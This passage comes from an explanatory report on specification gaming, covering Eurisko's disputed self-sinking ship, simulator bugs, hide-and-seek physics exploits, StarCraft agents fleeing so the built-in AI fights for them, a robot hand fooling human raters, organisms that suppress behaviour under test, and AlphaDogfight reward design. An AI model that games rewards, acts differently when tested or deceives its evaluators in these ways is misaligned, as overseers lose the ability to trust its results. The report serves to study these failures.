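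Online encyclopaedia entries then built on Gladwell's account. They describe the 1981 ships as stationary and lightly armoured, and say the program won again in 1982 with much the same strategy because it discovered that it could destroy its own ships. Lenat's 1983 papers contradict almost all of this. His second fleet was nearly the reverse of his first, and he credits the 1982 win to other features.

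| Account | Fleet of 1981 | Fleet of 1982 | Self-sinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat, 1983 | Slow, heavily armoured | Mostly fast and unarmoured | One damaged ship, under the 1982 rules |
| Johnson, 1984 | Slow, heavily armoured | Not described | Not mentioned |
| Drexler, 1986 | "Strange-looking" | "Very different" | Not mentioned |
| Gladwell, 2009 | Immobile, defenceless | Adapted to a new agility rule | Any damaged ship |
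| Online encyclopaedias | Stationary, lightly armoured | Much the same as 1981 | The reason for the second win |

Other retellings describe the 1981 fleet as faster than it was. A magazine article quoted at the start of *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* says Eurisko outmanoeuvred its rivals' lumbering battleships with agile little spacecraft, but Eurisko's ships were the lumbering ones. The player who quoted the article thought the self-sinking trick was meant to keep up the fleet's speed. It is easy to confuse speed with agility, which matters in this game because it makes a ship hard to hit.

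Lenat himself is partly responsible for the versions set at sea. In the passage on R7 he never mentions Traveller or outer space. He calls the task the design of naval fleets and writes of fighters with "sailing" equipment that become "airborne", so anyone who knew only that passage would picture an ocean. Drexler called TCS "a futuristic naval war game", and a reteller who dropped the word "futuristic" would have moved the game to the sea. The versions with a convoy are further from the original. Ships in a convoy have to arrive together, so the slowest holds up the rest, and the idea of sinking it is easy to grasp. TCS fleets had no cargo to deliver, and if one damaged ship held back the others, it did so because of a scoring formula.

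### The case against Lenat

Some readers doubt that the self-sinking ship existed. The most detailed criticism comes from a commenter who checked the booklets for TCS and High Guard, the Traveller supplement with the rules for building warships and fighting with them. According to this commenter, the rules allow ships to fire only on the enemy, so the story must be a fabrication. The commenter also disputes Lenat's accounts of the fuel tenders and the lifeboat, and says that the tournament's organizers deny having threatened to cancel it. The commenter argues that Lenat got so many checkable details wrong that nobody should rely on his account of things others can't check, such as what his program did overnight.

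The objection about firing depends on which rules were in force. High Guard came out in 1979, and its second edition, in 1980, completely replaced the chapters on construction and combat. Traveller Wiki's *Errata High Guard* lists further official changes, including the "Rules and Rulings" section of the 1981 TCS booklet and later magazine rules on crew casualties, powering down and evacuation. The tournament organisers then made their own changes for 1982, and Lenat places the self-sinking ship among the loopholes that those changes created.

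A ban in the ordinary booklets is therefore evidence against the story but does not refute it. If ships could normally fire only on the enemy, the story can be true only if the organisers relaxed that rule, perhaps by accident, or left some other way for a captain to destroy his own ship. They had no obvious reason to do either. But by Lenat's account they announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, so players had little time to point out a mistake in the wording.

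Eurisko may also have sunk its own ships in practice but not in the tournament. It fought its practice battles under the rules as Lenat had typed them in. If his program accepted any ship as a target, including Eurisko's own, Eurisko could have discovered self-sinking there even though a referee would have forbidden it. That would still count as specification gaming, but the loophole would have been in Lenat's simulator rather than in TCS.

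Lenat writes that the tiny lifeboat had "no offense whatsoever". The commenter replies that under the tournament rules a fleet with no working weapons had lost, so an unarmed lifeboat could not have prevented defeat. But in the published list, the code for the Wasp class includes one battery of missiles. A fleet reduced to its Wasps would still have been armed, so the objection applies only to Lenat's description of the ship. He simplified an apparently legal design until it sounded illegal, and his one sentence on the self-sinking ship may be a similar simplification.

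His 2009 interview with a journalist contradicts his 1983 papers in places, but this gives little reason to distrust the papers, which agree with one another, with Johnson and, on the main points, with the fleet list. The interview is poor evidence for anything the papers do not contain.

The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself, and his papers describe its heuristics in ordinary prose with few details of how they worked. When people asked for the code in later decades, he said he had kept no copy. On an AI forum, one critic was astonished that other researchers, textbook writers and journalists had taken Lenat's word for what the program did. For forty years, nobody outside his circle could check whether Eurisko had designed the fleets, whether Lenat had designed them using a calculator, or how much of the work each had done.

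Lenat's defenders cite two tournament wins, a fleet list printed in 1981 and a paper published soon afterwards in a scientific journal. These are good evidence for the fleets in general, but much weaker evidence that the program sank its own damaged ships. The list describes a different year's fleet, the program could have won the second tournament without sinking its own ships, and the paper is Lenat's own statement of the claim.

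The later accounts also add no independent support. Some 35 years later, Pete tried to learn as much as possible about both tournaments. The main materials were the 1981 fleet list, Lenat's academic paper, and the articles by Johnson and Gladwell, who had both interviewed Lenat. Everything except the fleet list therefore traces back to Lenat, who had good reason to present his program as inventive. None of his 1982 opponents seems to have left an account of a ship firing on itself.

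### The code turns up

The secrecy ended in 2023, the year Lenat died. White_Flame describes the discovery in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. That November, White_Flame recalled that Lenat's doctoral thesis gave AM's exact location on Stanford's computers, with a joke that anyone who wanted to steal it should take all four files. "AM" was hopeless as a search term, but the file names were distinctive, and searching for them led to SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's artificial-intelligence laboratory. A directory there under Lenat's initials held AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller.

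Earlier searches missed the directory because it was password-protected until Lenat died. His statement that he had no copy was wrong in one sense, since copies survived under his old account, but he may well not have known that the archive had them.

Another programmer, seveno4, soon had Eurisko running in Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the programming system Lenat wrote it in. White_Flame said this took "almost no changes". The instructions posted with Lenat's program are short enough for a hobbyist to follow. The user compiles one file, loads it, turns on a graphical display with the command "Snazzy", and starts the program with a number from 0 to 100 that controls how much it prints.

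Some sceptics had suspected that Eurisko was a sham. A working program rules out the strongest form of that suspicion, but it is not yet evidence about the fleets. The posted instructions do not mention Traveller. According to a 2024 thread on a Traveller forum, *Eurisko lives*, the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller material later, but no release seems to have followed. The files may also be hard to sort. White_Flame found that those for Eurisko and Traveller were less clearly separated than those for AM, and put a question mark after "Traveller" in the announcement's title.

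### Records and experiments that could settle it

The final rules for the 1982 tournament would be the quickest way to check whether the trick was legal, provided they define fleet agility and specify what a ship could fire at, or how else a captain could get rid of one. A copy of the 1982 fleet list would help less, because any armed ship could in principle fire on itself, so the design codes might look ordinary. A referee's notes or a letter from one of the losing players would be better evidence that the trick was used in play.

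The Traveller files could also help establish whether Eurisko found the trick at all. If they include Lenat's battle program, a programmer can check whether it sets a fleet's agility to that of its least agile ship and whether it lets a ship target itself. If it does neither, Eurisko could not have discovered self-sinking as he describes, at least with that version of the code. If it does both, the discovery was possible, and someone could rerun Eurisko to see whether it finds the trick again.

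Even a successful rerun would leave some doubt about what happened in 1982. Nobody can repeat Lenat's morning culls without a record of them. A user who knows the story might also steer the program towards it without meaning to.

The first test of the proposed replication of the win without Eurisko would be whether the new program, given the 1981 rules, produces something like the 1981 fleet. Nobody has an archive of the other entries, so the only realistic opponents for a new fleet would be reconstructions. One player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* calls the job a fairly trivial computing exercise. Others reply that it can't have been trivial in 1981, or more entrants would have done it, and that calculating damage is easy but deciding which ships to put in the line is not.

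A replication of the self-sinking ship case would have to use the 1982 rules, and the result would depend heavily on how the programmer coded the legal moves. Coding the move as "choose an enemy ship and fire" would rule out the tactic. If the move were instead "choose a ship and fire", a persistent search would probably find the tactic, provided that one crippled ship really did slow the whole fleet. A fair replication would copy the wording of the 1982 rules as closely as possible, which again requires finding them.

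Simple simulations could at least test whether the trick was worth using. A programmer could run the same battles many times, with and without an order for the first damaged ship to sink itself, under different definitions of fleet agility. If the order didn't help under any plausible definition, Lenat's sentence would be much harder to believe.

The best evidence would be a saved Eurisko file from the first half of 1982 that contained the self-sinking design. The entry for the design's creator might show whether R7 produced it or Lenat typed it in himself. A historian would still have to treat that entry with care, because H59 had been adding its own name to such entries as the discoverer.

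## Published experiments with evolved and trained agents in research simulators

Unlike the outsiders who wondered about Eurisko's practice battles, researchers who train agents in their own simulators can investigate when an agent scores suspiciously well. They can replay what it did, trace the trick to a particular calculation or rule, change it, and train again.

### A braking force too large to store

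In 1997 Robert Feldt, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and a controller adjusts the drums' brake pressure as the cable runs out. According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator.

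The simulator miscalculated the force when the hook caught the cable, because a number too large for the space reserved for it rolled over to zero. The controllers braked with enormous force, which the simulator sometimes recorded as zero, so they received a perfect score for limiting the force on the aircraft and its pilot.

Suppose, for example, that any force above 100 kilonewtons would damage the aircraft, and that a program stores the force in kilonewtons using eight binary digits, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. The number 256 needs a ninth digit, which the program drops, leaving eight zeros. In general, the program stores the remainder after dividing the true force by 256.

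| True force | Stored force | Verdict on the stored force |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | Safe |
| 150 | 150 | Too harsh |
| 255 | 255 | Far too harsh |
| 256 | 0 | Perfect |
| 300 | 44 | Safe |
| 512 | 0 | Perfect |

A search that increased the force only in small steps would probably miss this loophole, because the score gets steadily worse between 100 and 255. Evolution can skip that range because Feldt's controllers were formulas built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a random formula can easily produce a huge number. Cubing a speed of 80 gives 512,000, which the eight-bit program would store as 0. If the true forces were huge and roughly random, about two in five would be stored as 100 or less and pass as safe. A large first generation would contain many such controllers.

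Feldt ran the experiment and co-wrote Lehman and colleagues' collection, so the account is first-hand, but he gave it some twenty years later and its details are slightly imprecise. The collection puts the system on an aircraft carrier, whereas *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes one that stops aircraft on a runway. The collection also calls the error a floating-point overflow. Rolling over to zero is typical of whole numbers, while the usual floating-point formats turn an oversized result into infinity. Perhaps the simulator converted one kind of number into the other.

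An aircraft that feels no force does not slow down, so it should have run off the end of the cable and scored badly. Either the simulator used one number to slow the aircraft and another to calculate the stress on it, or the score at that stage gave too little weight to where the aircraft stopped. Lehman and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy or describe the repair.

The 1998 experiment suggests how hard the task is without the bug. The controller had to stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms, landing at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. It also had to keep the force on the cable under 360 kilonewtons, the pilot's deceleration under 2.8 g, and the force on the hook within the aircraft's structural limit. Feldt penalised controllers for breaking each requirement. If an aircraft overran the cable, its controller received at least 80% of the maximum penalty for overrunning,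 plus more for any speed the aircraft still had, so a controller could not score well by never braking.

Feldt ran the search 80 times, evolving 1,000 programs for 200 generations each time, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. The best of the 80 failed 392 tests, and the 80 averaged about 1,300 failures. In his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), Feldt concluded that the task had been too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. The controllers of 1997 therefore could not have been as close to perfect as they had appeared.

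A follow-up paper shows how such a bug could mislead an engineer. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, examined 400 evolved controllers and found that none had exceeded the cable's force limit. He suggested that the cable might be stronger than necessary and that a cheaper one might do. He was probably right, because the heaviest landings in his tests carried 88.1 million joules of energy, and absorbing that evenly over 335 metres takes about 263 kilonewtons, well under the limit of 360. Many of the controllers did exceed the hook limit, so by then the simulator was registering excessive forces there. But if the cable force had been overflowing, Feldt would also have found no violations of the cable limit, and he might have recommended a weaker cable for a system that was already breaking the stronger one.

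Feldt warned in 1998 that the evaluation software must be free of errors, because it assesses every program and is therefore a single point of failure. He also reasoned that if evolution is good at finding errors in software, programmers can use it to look for them. His thesis describes a workbench that searches for revealing tests of a program. In a small case study, it exposed faults in both the program and its specification.

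### Missile evasion and fighter manoeuvres

Evolved combat tactics are harder to classify, because a trick that beats a simulated enemy might also beat a real one. *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition* (Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz, 1990), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, described how a program could learn tactical rules from a simple flight simulator. The system, SAMUEL, uses a genetic algorithm to evolve sets of rules that link an aircraft's sensor readings to the actions it should take.

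In the task they introduced, one aircraft tries to escape one missile in two dimensions. The missile is faster and keeps steering towards the predicted point of interception. The aircraft has six sensors that report on the missile, but the simulation contains no information about how to evade it.

The objective here is difficult to game, because an aircraft that escapes has done what its designers wanted. Any loophole is more likely to be in the model of the missile. For example, if the simulated missile calculated the meeting point from the aircraft's heading at that instant, an aircraft that kept reversing its turn would send it towards one wrong place after another. That would be a good tactic if real missiles had the same weakness, but a simulator exploit if they allowed for weaving. The rules and the score would be the same either way, so nobody could tell which it was without knowing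 about real missiles.

Several experiments by Grefenstette and colleagues deal with differences between the simulator where rules are learned and the environment where they are tested. If a set of rules still works after the missile or the sensors change, it probably does not depend on one error in the training simulator. Researchers who later used SAMUEL for autonomous vehicles set out to show that behaviours learned in simulation also worked on physical machines.

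*Classifier systems in combat* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000) used a related method to find new manoeuvres for advanced fighters. A learning classifier system keeps a population of if-then rules, strengthens those that lead to good results, and breeds new rules from the strong ones. The researchers wanted novel manoeuvres, so a surprising result was a success rather than evidence of gaming.

The researchers were looking for tactics at a high angle of attack, when an aircraft's nose points well away from its direction of travel. Pilots have had less practice at such angles, which makes them a promising place to look for new tactics. Simulator errors are also likely there, because the smooth flow of air over the wings breaks down and becomes hard to model. A manoeuvre that nobody has flown before might therefore be a discovery, or it might depend on lift that a real wing would not produce.

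Smith and colleagues had both sides in the fight learn. A fighter that trains against a fixed opponent can win by exploiting a habit of that opponent, but an opponent that also learns will usually drop the habit. Both fighters can still exploit errors in the physics, because they fly in the same simulator.

Both papers present their results as tactics, and there is no good reason to reclassify them as gaming. To show that a manoeuvre was an exploit, someone would have to find the error it depended on, as Feldt did, or run the same rules in a more accurate simulator and see them fail.

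### Monsters that stopped shooting

Some researchers now train agents in simulators produced by machine learning. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built one that copied a scenario from the shooting game Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs launched by monsters. The score was the number of time steps the player survived.

Ha and Schmidhuber's system had three parts. One neural network compressed each image from the game into a short list of numbers. A second network learned to predict the next list from the current one and the player's action, so it could imitate the game without running it. The third part, a very small controller, chose the player's moves. They trained the controller entirely inside the imitation, using an evolutionary algorithm.

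In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that kept the monsters from firing at all during some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved "in a way to extinguish the fireballs", the researchers wrote (quoted in Dharna and colleagues). No player could do this in the real game, where the program decides when a monster fires and how a fireball moves. In the copy, a fireball was only a prediction based on recent images and actions, so the right sequence of actions could lead the network to predict that it would disappear.

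Ha and Schmidhuber pointed out that they had made this easier by letting the controller read the prediction network's internal state, which is like letting a player see the game engine's memory. The controller could therefore learn which movements pushed the network into a state where fireballs were unlikely. They warned that such a policy does well in the copy but fails in the actual game, usually because it takes the agent into situations unlike the training data, where the network's predictions are wrong.

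They responded by making the copy more random. The prediction network gives a range of possible next images with different probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often the copy picks an unlikely one. In a common form of this adjustment, each probability *p* becomes proportional to *p*^(1/*τ*), where *τ* is the temperature. Suppose the agent has manoeuvred the network into a state where a monster has only a 10% chance of firing at each opportunity.

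| Temperature | Chance of a shot at each opportunity | Chance of no shot in 20 opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.3% |

These figures are invented, and the real network chose among many possibilities instead of two, but the effect is similar. An agent that keeps the monsters from firing can rely on that trick at a low temperature, but at a high temperature some monsters will fire anyway, and the agent has to learn to dodge.

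Ha and Schmidhuber found that agents that did well at higher temperatures generally did better in the real game. One agent survived for about 900 time steps in the copy. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of their paper, reports that this agent averaged 1,092 steps in the real game, where the required score was 750. It did better in the real game because the added randomness had made the copy harder. An agent that depended on errors in the copy should have done worse in the real game.

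The copy was still poor and could not even keep track of the exact number of monsters. Randomness made its errors too unreliable to exploit without correcting them, which is useful when nobody can find and repair each one. The method must have a limit, though, because a copy that was random enough would leave the agent nothing to learn.

The real game was a good test because the controller had not trained on it. A test loses much of this value once its results influence which candidates survive. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria, who was studying self-copying programs, tried to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. He measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted the fast ones, yet copying speeds in the main population began to rise. The programs had evolved to stop copying when given the test's inputs, which were always the same.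 When he varied the inputs, the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking the copying speed of each lineage in the main population.

### Hide-and-seek with faulty physics

Researchers at OpenAI, led by Bowen Baker, used reinforcement learning to train two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders got a head start and earned rewards for staying out of sight, while the seekers earned rewards for finding them. The researchers hoped that competition would push both teams towards increasingly clever strategies that people might try.

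Dharna and colleagues report that the playground at first had no boundary. The hiders used their head start to pick up a wall, then ran backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. This was physically valid, but human players know to stay within the playing area, and nobody had given the agents that rule. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

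The competition then went more or less as the researchers had hoped. The hiders blocked doorways with boxes that they locked in place, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Later, both teams began to exploit the simulator's physics.

The seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the hiders' shelter. A real person can't do this, because pushing forwards while standing on a box pushes the box backwards with the same force, and the two forces cancel out for the person and box together. In the simulator, an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was on the ground, with no opposite force on the box, so the agent and box moved forwards together.

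The hiders found a different fault that let them push a ramp through the wall at a corner of the playground, if they got the angle right, so that the seekers could no longer use it.

The objective in these later cases was sound. The seekers reached the hiders, and the hiders took a ramp away from them, so a better reward for finding or hiding would not have prevented either trick. Training both sides did not prevent them either. Competition may make such exploits more likely, because the first team to discover a fault gains an advantage over one that follows the intended rules.

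Changing the score can also produce another trick. In an experiment in Lehman and colleagues' collection, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked their foot up and fell head first, and their scores were nearly ten times better. Krcah discovered only by watching them that they were not jumping.

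### Combat video games

Researchers who use video games to simulate battles rely on a great deal of software they did not write. NERO used evolution to train teams of simulated robots while a person played the game. Players could put up walls to teach the robots to get round obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that during development the robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls, because of a little-known bug in the commercial game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked round the walls.

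That exploit was obvious to anyone watching. A case that was harder to detect comes from the StarCraft II project mentioned earlier, in which agents let enemy shields recover so that they could shoot them down again. Those agents were exploiting a reward for damage, and one natural fix is to reward only the result of the battle. In other experiments, the team trained agents without such intermediate rewards. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards rose and that the team thought the agents were learning to win.

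The researchers examined the agents' behaviour and found that they were running away. The training software controlled the units only within a certain area. When units left it, StarCraft II's built-in computer player, which was fairly good, took back control and fought the battle for them. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

Counting kills would expose the invented fighter that never shoots, but it would have made these agents look excellent, because enemy units really died and the battles were really won. The researchers wanted the trained agents to do the fighting, but neither the reward nor any ordinary measure of success in battle recorded who was in control. Someone who saw only the rising rewards would therefore have had no reason to suspect a problem. The experiments date from 2019, but both researchers' first-hand accounts appeared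 only in 2026, in Dharna and colleagues' collection.

Watching the agents exposed the trick in StarCraft, but human observers can also be fooled. In another experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand, and their judgements of whether it was grasping an object served as the reward. The hand learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object behind it. The researchers had to add visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

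In the fantasy game NetHack, a player wins by retrieving an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon full of monsters and returning to the surface. Wins are so rare that researchers commonly reward agents for the game's score instead, which includes points for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, making no progress towards the amulet.

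In 2024 Martin Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgements of what looked like progress in NetHack to train a second model, which then rewarded an agent as it played. In one test, the agent had to reach the Oracle, a character found between the fourth and ninth levels. It succeeded 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate, but the researchers found that it never left the first level.

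The agent had learned to hunt, kill and eat a monster called a yellow mould. Eating it makes the player's character hallucinate, and every monster on the screen then changes its appearance at each step. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The success check tested only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so it recorded that the agent had reached the Oracle.

The loophole was in the success check, so a high success rate did not show that the agent had done the task as intended. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding the loophole. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that the language model's guidance had led their agent to explore more widely and discover rarer features of the game.

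## Air and naval combat agents, from simulator to flight test

Military developers train agents in simulators because they want to use them in real aircraft and ships. A tactic that depends on a badly chosen score or a missing rule could get people killed there, whereas a NetHack agent that fakes a meeting with the Oracle spoils only a research result.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known public test of such agents is DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams wrote programs to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights using only guns, and the final event ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020) describes the format. On the first day the programs faced five types of opponent from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, including a "zombie" that flew like a cruise missile or a large drone.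 On the second day they fought one another, and the best four went on to the semi-finals. Heron Systems, a company with 30 employees, beat Aurora Flight Sciences and then Lockheed Martin to win.

Heron's program then fought a human pilot, callsign "Banger", who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. It won all five fights, and he never hit it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, he began by following the standard rules, then tried to learn the program's methods, and survived longer in each round.

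Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), who built Lockheed Martin's entry, report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* that their program was one of four, including Heron's, that beat the human pilot 5–0. His defeat was therefore probably due more to conditions that all four programs shared than to Heron's particular tactics.

One of those conditions was perfect information. The simulator gave each program the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft. Banger flew in a virtual-reality cockpit, where an icon pointed towards his opponent when it was out of view. A fighter pilot who co-hosted the event called the aim of Heron's program "superhuman", but Aviation Today (2020) noted that no pilot in a real war has perfect information about both aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine exaggerates when it credits the program with adjustments at a "nanosecond level",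 since the simulator accepted new control inputs only 50 times a second, or once every 20 million nanoseconds.

The guns fired no simulated bullets. A fighter did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. Each aircraft started with a health of 1, and at a distance of *d* feet it lost health at a rate of

(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500 per second.

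A kill would take 25 seconds of steady aim from 2,900 feet away but only one second from 500 feet. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stood in for the ground. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

This formula rewards getting close, regardless of which way the enemy is facing. Heron's program exploited this by flying straight at its opponents and shooting until the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) called the contest "playing chicken".

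This worked because a single head-on pass could do enough damage for a kill. The damage rate averages one half over the 2,500 feet of the firing zone, and two aircraft closing at *v* feet per second cross that zone in 2,500/*v* seconds, so a fighter with perfect aim does 1,250/*v* of damage. At a closing speed of 1,100 feet per second (750 miles per hour), that is 1.14, enough for a kill. A fighter that turns away at 800 feet does only 0.88, which is too little.

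Lockheed's program turned away at about 800 feet, while Heron's kept coming. On these figures, Heron's would make the kill at about 655 feet with 12% of its health left. Pope and colleagues describe almost exactly this result. In most fights, Lockheed's program did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, and Heron's won with very little health left. Lockheed's program scored 7% more shots in total, but from farther away. When it survived the first pass, it could usually gain a commanding position.

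### What Lockheed Martin rewarded

Lockheed's program, PHANG-MAN, had three separately trained policies and a selector that chose among them ten times a second. One policy tried to get behind the enemy and stay there, and the other two were "shooters". The team's longer paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, gives the formula for each reward. The last column of this table is an inference about what each reward term would encourage on its own.

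| Term | What it scores | Behaviour it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Up to 1 point for pointing at the enemy from behind, and −1 for being in front of it | Following an enemy without finishing it off |
| Track angle | A penalty for pointing away from the enemy | Attacking from any direction, including head-on |
| Closure | Points for approaching from behind, mostly at long range | Rushing in and overshooting |
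| Too close | A penalty for crowding an enemy from behind | Hanging back |
| Own aim | A large reward for pointing within about 1 degree of an enemy in range | Collecting weak hits from far away |
| Enemy's aim | A penalty when the enemy does the same | Breaking off a winning attack |
| Hard deck | A penalty of up to 4 points for flying low | Refusing to follow an enemy down |

The choice of one reward term determined whether agents chased the enemy or also attacked head-on. Under the relative-position formula, an agent directly in front of its enemy scores −1 no matter where its own nose points, so a head-on approach scores as badly as being chased. The team used that term for the policy that gets behind the enemy. For the two shooting policies they used track angle, which depends only on where the agent itself is pointing, and these policies learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

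The team suspects that PHANG-MAN turned away from Heron because of a change they had made in training. Fights often ended moments after the first hit, which gave the shooters little to learn from, so the team multiplied both aircraft's health by ten. A pass that did 0.88 damage would almost destroy an aircraft in the tournament, but in training it took off less than 9% of the aircraft's health. An agent trained that way would do better to prepare for the next pass than to keep attacking on the current one.

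The published formulas suggest a second cause. These are the selector's rewards at several distances, next to the damage the tournament awarded.

| Distance (feet) | Tournament damage per second | Reward for aiming at the enemy | Penalty when the enemy aims back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,200 | 0.72 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 600 | 0.96 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

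In a head-on pass, the reward for shooting and the penalty for being shot at roughly canceled until the aircraft were about 1,200 feet apart. Closer in, the reward disappeared but the penalty stayed the same, so the agent gained by turning away at the range where the tournament's guns were deadliest. All three policies used the same distance limits.

If that explanation is right, this was a mild case of reward hacking. Turning away raised the training score but lost fights the team wanted to win. Whoever chose those limits may have wanted the aircraft to keep a sensible distance, but the tournament didn't reward that.

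The team also acknowledges a flaw similar to the one in the StarCraft experiment, where agents let enemy shields recover. PHANG-MAN had no information about its opponent's remaining health and got no bonus for destroying it, so an opponent one hit from destruction was worth no more than an undamaged one. The team concluded that it had inadvertently trained the agent to give away near victories. The natural fix is to show the agent its opponent's remaining health and reward it for the kill.

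In the paper's formulas, the penalty for being shot at has a minus sign in front of it and is multiplied by a number that is also negative, so an agent trained on the equations as written would be rewarded for being shot at. The error is almost certainly in the paper and not in the program, because PHANG-MAN did try to avoid gunfire.

Lockheed's tests give one reason designers use shaping terms despite the many ways they can go wrong. The team had each version of the agent fight 300 times against three earlier opponents. The version they submitted won 134 more fights than it lost. A later version, whose selector had only the two aiming terms, had a margin of 91. When the team restored the penalties for track angle and low flying, keeping the same three policies, two versions reached margins of 119 and 126. The team had also changed the mix of starting positions, so the shaping terms may not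 account for all of the improvement.

### Fleeing, and winning by the ground

Because an aircraft loses when it crosses the 1,000-foot hard deck, a program could try to win by luring its opponent down. The 13 versions of PHANG-MAN won 2,189 of their test fights, and in 86 of these (about 4%) the opponent had gone below the deck. The team does not record whether these opponents were lured down or went there by mistake. They do mention that when an opponent forced many deck hits, it was a sign that the agent needed a policy with better low-altitude tactics.

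Pilots can also drag an enemy towards real ground, so the tactic is not in itself a loophole. But the imaginary floor makes it easier, because a real aircraft that dropped below it to 990 feet would still be flying.

Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reports that another entrant, Perspecta Labs' program, fled from one of the laboratory's opponents on the first day and tried the same tactic on the second, but failed both times. Staying away for 300 seconds would have turned a likely loss into a draw. Some entrants used hand-written rules instead of learning, so a programmer might have chosen this tactic. Without the reward or the code, nobody can establish that it was reward hacking.

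### Was the head-on attack a loophole?

Air Force instructions limit how F-16 pilots practise dogfighting. For example, Air & Space Forces Magazine says pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other and must observe a limit on "angle of attack" when firing the gun. The second rule presumably concerns the direction from which a pilot attacks, which would rule out nose-to-nose gun attacks. Heron's program had no such limits. The magazine says this gave the program an advantage, and that it exploited habits its human opponent had learned from the rules.

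Those rules exist to keep pilots alive in training, and a pilot in a real war might break them. There is even less reason for an uncrewed aircraft to follow them. Heron's program also stayed within the F-16's physical limits, including its g limit. On this view, the program found a good tactic that human pilots have trained themselves not to use.

But the simulator left out much of what makes a head-on attack dangerous. The published rules list only two ways to lose, gunfire and the hard deck, so two aircraft could apparently fly through each other without penalty. A program that won with 12% of its health left started the next fight at full strength, much as the Traveller tournament restored Lenat's fleet between battles. In war, an aircraft that had taken that much cannon fire would probably not get home. The attack also required aim accurate to about a degree at very high closing speeds,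 and the program aimed with perfect knowledge of the enemy's position.

Charging was a sound tactic for some purposes and a loophole for others. It was the right way for Heron to win the tournament. A commander with cheap uncrewed aircraft might accept the same exchange, provided their sensors were good enough. But its value as evidence of how to fly a crewed fighter depends on risks that the score left out. Retraining the programs with noisy sensors, a penalty for collisions, and damage that carries over between fights would test this. If they still charged, the case for calling the tactic a discovery would be much stronger.

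### Rewards in newer air-combat research

Researchers still build air combat rewards from the same kinds of terms. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives 1,000 points for a victory, −1,000 for a defeat and 0 for any other outcome. It adds smaller rewards at each step for pointing at a nearby enemy, and a penalty when a missile is approaching.

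Taken alone, the points for winning and losing can teach an agent to avoid battle. An agent that wins a fraction *p* of its decisive fights expects 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) points from each, which is negative if *p* is below one half, while running away scores zero. Early in training, almost any agent facing a competent opponent wins less than half of its decisive fights, and the missile penalty lowers the expected score from fighting further. The reward for pointing at a nearby enemy counteracts the incentive to run away, because an agent that does so cannot collect it.

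That reward can also encourage head-on attacks. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) uses a similar one, which is highest when the agent's nose points at a nearby enemy, whichever way the enemy is facing. Lockheed's shooters had the same kind of term and learned to attack this way. This may matter less in fights with long-range missiles, where pilots often have to face the enemy to attack. *DRG-MAPPO* gives no reward for teamwork, such as several aircraft attacking one target, to avoid "reward over-engineering". This leaves agents fewer terms to exploit, but the designers have to hope that cooperation emerges from the remaining ones.

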